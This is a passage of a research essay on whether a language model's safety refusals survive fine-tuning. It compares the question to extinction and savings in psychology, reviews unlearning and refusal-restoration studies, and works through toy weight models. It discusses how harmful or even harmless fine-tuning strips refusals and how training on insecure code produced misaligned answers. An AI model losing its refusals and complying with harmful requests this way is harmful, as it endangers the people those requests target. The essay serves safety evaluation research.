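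Ordinary fine-tuning also has no step for deciding whether the new examples come from a new cause. LoRA adds new weights, but they act on every prompt, not only those that resemble the new data. A network could still learn to tell situations apart without such a step. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers mainly to prompts that looked like the coding tasks. That resembles renewal, in which a behavior depends on the setting where the animal learned it.

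Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a model that nobody is training, because its weights don't change with time. A tester therefore has to change the prompt or train the model further to see whether refusals come back.

The closest match to extinction is fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, because the old trigger then appears with a new outcome. Harmless fine-tuning never presents the trigger, so losing refusals that way is like a rat losing its fear of the tone after lessons about something else. Psychologists studied a similar case with lists that paired syllables with adjectives. When both the syllables and the adjectives in the second list were new, people still forgot some of the first list, though presumably no syllable had two competing answers.

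Delprato reports an explanation from a 1964 study by McGovern, who had earlier worked with Underwood under the name Barnes. McGovern proposed that people link each adjective to its syllable and also link all the adjectives to the general setting of the experiment. The second list is learned in the same setting, so learning it can weaken the link between the setting and the first adjectives even if the individual pairs stay intact. If so, people should still do well when they see the old syllables and adjectives and only have to match them, and McGovern's results largely agreed with her predictions. In the two-weight model, "is a request" corresponds to the setting, since harmless training changes only the weight on that shared feature.

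## Whether quick recovery shows that the rule was still stored

Rats usually relearn a fear after extinction faster than they learned it the first time, which suggests that part of the old memory survived. The most common test of forgetting in AI models uses the same reasoning. If a few examples bring a lost behavior back, many researchers conclude that training had suppressed it without erasing it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, tries to remove a concept from a model, then trains the model on paragraphs about that concept that leave out the answers to the test questions. It takes any recovery as a sign that the information was only suppressed. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes spurious forgetting, which 50 to 100 examples can often reverse, from true forgetting, which takes extensive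 retraining to reverse.

The four views also disagree about whether quick recovery shows that the rule was still stored. This inference matters most to the third view because, if sound, it would let researchers detect a stored rule without finding it inside the network. On the fourth view, a retrained model's behavior is at best indirect evidence about the model before retraining.

### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who memorized lists of nonsense syllables, described the effect in 1885. Savings is the share of the original effort that a learner is spared the second time:

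savings = (effort of first learning − effort of relearning) / effort of first learning

A list that took 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn gives savings of 40%. Zhou (2026) recounts in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* that this measure can detect memories that people can neither recall nor recognize. Hetherington and Seidenberg, among others, also used it to help qualify early reports of catastrophic forgetting in networks.

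The formula compares a learner with its earlier self, but the learner may have changed in other ways since. Someone who has memorized fifty lists is probably better at memorizing lists in general. A researcher needs to know how long the same practiced person takes to learn a new list before attributing the savings to a memory of an old one.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for the inference in language models. The researchers trained small models to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b* before seemed to do something like this. After fine-tuning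 at a low learning rate, they could count *a* again once the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

They also retrained the models to count *a*. Models that had practiced both letters in their original training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with wrappers needed about 3,000. A control model that had first learned to count *b* took about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and learned it only at the higher of two learning rates. The models with wrappers therefore needed about a third fewer steps than the control.

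A second experiment used models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control whose original training had included no stories with twists. Two of the fine-tuned models began the retraining at the same level as the control, so comparing those two with it is fair.

| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, two models that had lost the ability | Control that never had it |
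|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists recovered faster than the control, which caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

Quick recovery is weaker evidence of stored refusals than it first appears. Jain and colleagues describe safety training as a wrapper over the model's ability to comply with harmful requests, and warn that later fine-tuning can accidentally remove the wrapper. If that happens, the refusals are gone, and they may return quickly only because a wrapper is quick to learn. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful prompts with an irrelevant sentence. It learned to do so within about 100 gradient steps, though presumably no such habit was stored in it beforehand.

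### Facts that outlast a habit

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a better way to test for stored facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other details. A model read statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. When the researchers then taught it facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 planned steps.

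The researchers then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps of training on new people scored nearly 100%, and one taken at the end scored 96%. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help guess another's, so the model must have kept the facts about the people it was tested on. These scores are much stronger evidence that the facts were still stored than the speed of recovery alone.

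But the model had learned both the facts and a habit of answering questions about them, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment. The facts survived, but the habit needed retraining and may well have been erased. Zheng and colleagues describe the first 150 steps as undoing it, because those steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training.

Refusing is more like the habit than the facts. A model that learns to refuse ten harmful requests will probably refuse others too, even if it never refused them before. So testing the model on new requests can't show that the rule was still stored, although testing it on new people did show that the facts were.

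Zheng and colleagues reduced the loss by freezing the lower layers of the network, which process the input first. In the best case, this raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned the new people almost perfectly. No other method that avoided storing old examples exceeded 23% with similar success on the new people. Replaying a fifth of the old data worked better than freezing, at 77%. Freezing also protected refusals in a chat model. After brief fine-tuning, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests when all its layers could change, but with only 1.2% when the bottom six were frozen. But because freezing prevents the loss, it can't show what remains in a model that has already lost its refusals.

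### Refusals restored by ten examples, or one

Refusals come back easily. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 until it refused none of the harmful requests in a test. After they trained it on ten refusals, it refused about 99% of those requests. Guo and colleagues also needed only ten refusals to bring compliance down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough.

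Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals by training on a single example of a refusal, which they chose from 256 candidates and repeated ten times. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three models fulfilled. The harmless fine-tuning taught them to summarize conversations.

| Model | Originally | After harmless fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
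|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

All three models ended up stricter than they began, so the recovery did more than restore the old rule. They still summarized conversations as well as before, so they hadn't started refusing everything. But this doesn't show whether they had become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful.

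Zhang, He and colleagues explain the quick recovery without assuming a stored rule. The gradient from one general refusal shared most of its main directions with the average gradient over the whole set of candidates. This means K is large between different harmful prompts, so a training step on one also changes the model's answers to the others. That could equally be true of a model learning to refuse for the first time.

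The researchers also learned little about the damage from the speed of recovery. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and each time it recovered within ten passes over the single refusal. Either the rule survived equally well in all three cases or the measure was too coarse to show a difference.

Without any retraining, Guo and colleagues made fine-tuned models begin their replies with an apology and let them continue. In a model that had originally received 256 extra safety examples, compliance fell from 86% to 35%. In one that had received about 10,000, it fell from 60% to 2%. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because an apology contains none. But a refusal naturally follows an apology, so a base model might also refuse after the same opening. The difference between the two models is more persuasive, since both got the same apology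 and compliance fell further in the one with more safety training.

### Retraining the three small models

The two-weight models show why the speed of recovery alone can mislead. All three score −2 on a harmful request, which gives a 12% chance of refusal. Suppose a developer trains each model to refuse that request. If *p* is the current probability of refusal, a gradient step adds η(1 − *p*) to each weight whose feature is present. A harmful request has both features, so both weights rise and the score increases by 2η(1 − *p*).

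The step depends on the score and the input, but not on how the two weights produce the score. With η at 0.5, the scores of all three models go from −2 to −1.1, −0.4 and 0.2 in the first three steps, and pass 2 on the eleventh. When the score reaches 2, each weight has risen by 2.

| Model | Weights before | Weights after | Harmful request | Harmless request | Harmful content, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
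| Original chat model | −2, 4 | | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Outweighed rule | −6, 4 | −4, 6 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Erased rule | −2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contrary rule | 1, −3 | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

On a harmless request, the first retrained model complies 98% of the time, the second is as likely to comply as to refuse, and the third refuses 95% of the time. The third model also keeps part of its contrary rule, since harmfulness still lowers its score. A tester who counts only refusals of harmful requests would report that all three had fully recovered.

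Slow recovery doesn't prove that the rule was erased either. A model with weights of −10 and 4 has the old rule at full strength, but its score on a harmful request is −6, so it would need 15 steps instead of 11 to reach a score above 2. Similarly, in the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the fine-tuned models relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new network learned them, even though their representations of those rules were intact.

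To tell whether the rule was still stored, it is therefore more useful to check what else returns with the behavior than how quickly the behavior returns. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports an extreme case in which, after one method of unlearning, a model regained the forgotten material within four or five passes over the examples, but its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep was 0%. A model that gave the relearned answer to everything would get the same scores.

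*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) measures refusals of both harmful and safe prompts, as a test of refusals needs to. One fine-tuned model refused every harmful prompt in the test, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. If the test had included only harmful prompts, the model would have looked perfectly safe and otherwise unchanged.

Researchers can also compare a repaired model with the original, prompt by prompt. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports how closely the two models' errors matched during a repair. By the third step, the correlation was 0.996 on harmful prompts. On ordinary prompts, it rose from 0.01 to only 0.46. The correlation would stay the same if every error grew by the same amount, so a high value doesn't mean that the errors are equal. Still, a repair can apparently bring a model much closer to the original on harmful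 prompts than on ordinary ones.

### When speed is informative

In a deep network, speed can carry some information, because the features inside the network are themselves products of training. We can see this by splitting the weight on harmfulness in two. Let *f* be how strongly an earlier layer detects harmfulness and *a* how much weight a later layer gives to what it detects:

score = w_s · (is a request) + a · f · (is harmful)

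The original chat model could have *f* = 2 and *a* = 2, which gives the same total weight of 4 as before. For a harmful request, the gradient of the score is 1 with respect to w_s, *f* with respect to *a*, and *a* with respect to *f*. The kernel of the request with itself is the sum of their squares:

K = 1 + f² + a²

For small steps, the initial speed of recovery is proportional to K. All the models below score −2 on a harmful request.

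| Model | w_s | f | a | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed rule | −6 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Contrary rule | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 7.25 |
| Erased rule, harm still detected | −2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Erased rule, harm no longer detected | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outweighed rule recovers fastest, as the usual inference assumes. But the contrary rule recovers second fastest, ahead of both erased rules, even though it is the furthest from the original. Recovery speed reflects how much usable machinery the network has, including machinery that currently does the opposite of what the rule required.

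The third row could also describe a model that learned to detect harmfulness from ordinary text and never had any safety training. Such a model would learn to refuse five times as fast as the model in the last row, and someone who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the first was recovering an old rule. Only w_s can change in the last model, so that model would learn to refuse every request, harmful or not.

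### A model that never had the rule

The relevant comparison is with a model that has the same general abilities but never learned the rule. Zhou made this comparison for individual facts, using a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 576 invented facts. In one condition, the model learned the right answer to a question. In a control condition, it saw the same names and answers but never together, and in a third it learned a wrong answer. The model then received the same further training in all three conditions, which removed most of the advantage of having learned the right answer.

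When Zhou retaught the correct answers, the model relearned the previously learned facts in about 0.7 fewer updates than it needed for those in the control condition. That difference is about 18% of the roughly four updates it needed to learn completely new facts. Because the model learned every kind of fact quickly, only the comparison with the control showed that it remembered anything. The advantage peaked after about two updates and had nearly disappeared by the sixteenth, so a test that checks less often could miss it.

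Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the savings. The wrong answer may, however, have interfered and hidden some benefit of that practice. The previously learned facts still had a small head start when relearning began, but the savings remained after Zhou adjusted for it.

Even when a model relearns a behavior faster than a good control, the advantage may come from something more general than the lost behavior. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. One model that switched from German to French soon recognized German hardly better than if it had ignored the audio. Models that had lost their first language still relearned it 14% faster than models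 that had never heard it. They also had an advantage over models that had started with a different but related language.

The traces of the lost language were mainly in the earliest layers, which process audio before the network sorts it into speech sounds such as vowels and consonants. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced those layers with layers from a model that had never been exposed to the language, most or all of the advantage disappeared. The models had kept some useful ways of processing the language's sounds, which is much less than retaining the language as a whole.

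Comparing a model's relearning only with its own first attempt can overstate what it remembers. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained robot-control models regained lost skills in less than 10% of the steps they had first needed, whereas models without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as before. But the pretrained models had learned other tasks in the meantime, and some of the speedup might have come from that practice, which could have helped them even with a skill they had never been taught. Training a copy on only those other tasks, then teaching it the missing skill, would show how much the practice helps.

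As a stricter control, *Erased, but Not Gone* uses retrained models that never saw the data to be forgotten. For two of the unlearning methods it examines, the unlearned models, given five examples, recovered sooner than any of the retrained models that recovered, and they kept their other abilities. This is good evidence that the two methods did not remove everything the models had learned from that data.

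For refusals, the corresponding experiment would start with two versions of a chat model that differ only in whether they had safety training. Research on emergent misalignment included a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so such models exist. Researchers would fine-tune both versions until they complied equally often with harmful requests and were equally likely to start a reply with a refusal. They would then train both on the same few refusals, testing them after every step on harmful requests, plainly harmless ones and harmless ones that sound harmful. If the version with safety training recovered faster and went back to its old answers on all three kinds of request, it probably kept something specific to its old rule. If both versions learned equally fast and changed in the same way, the refusals might return after ten examples because ten examples are enough to teach them.
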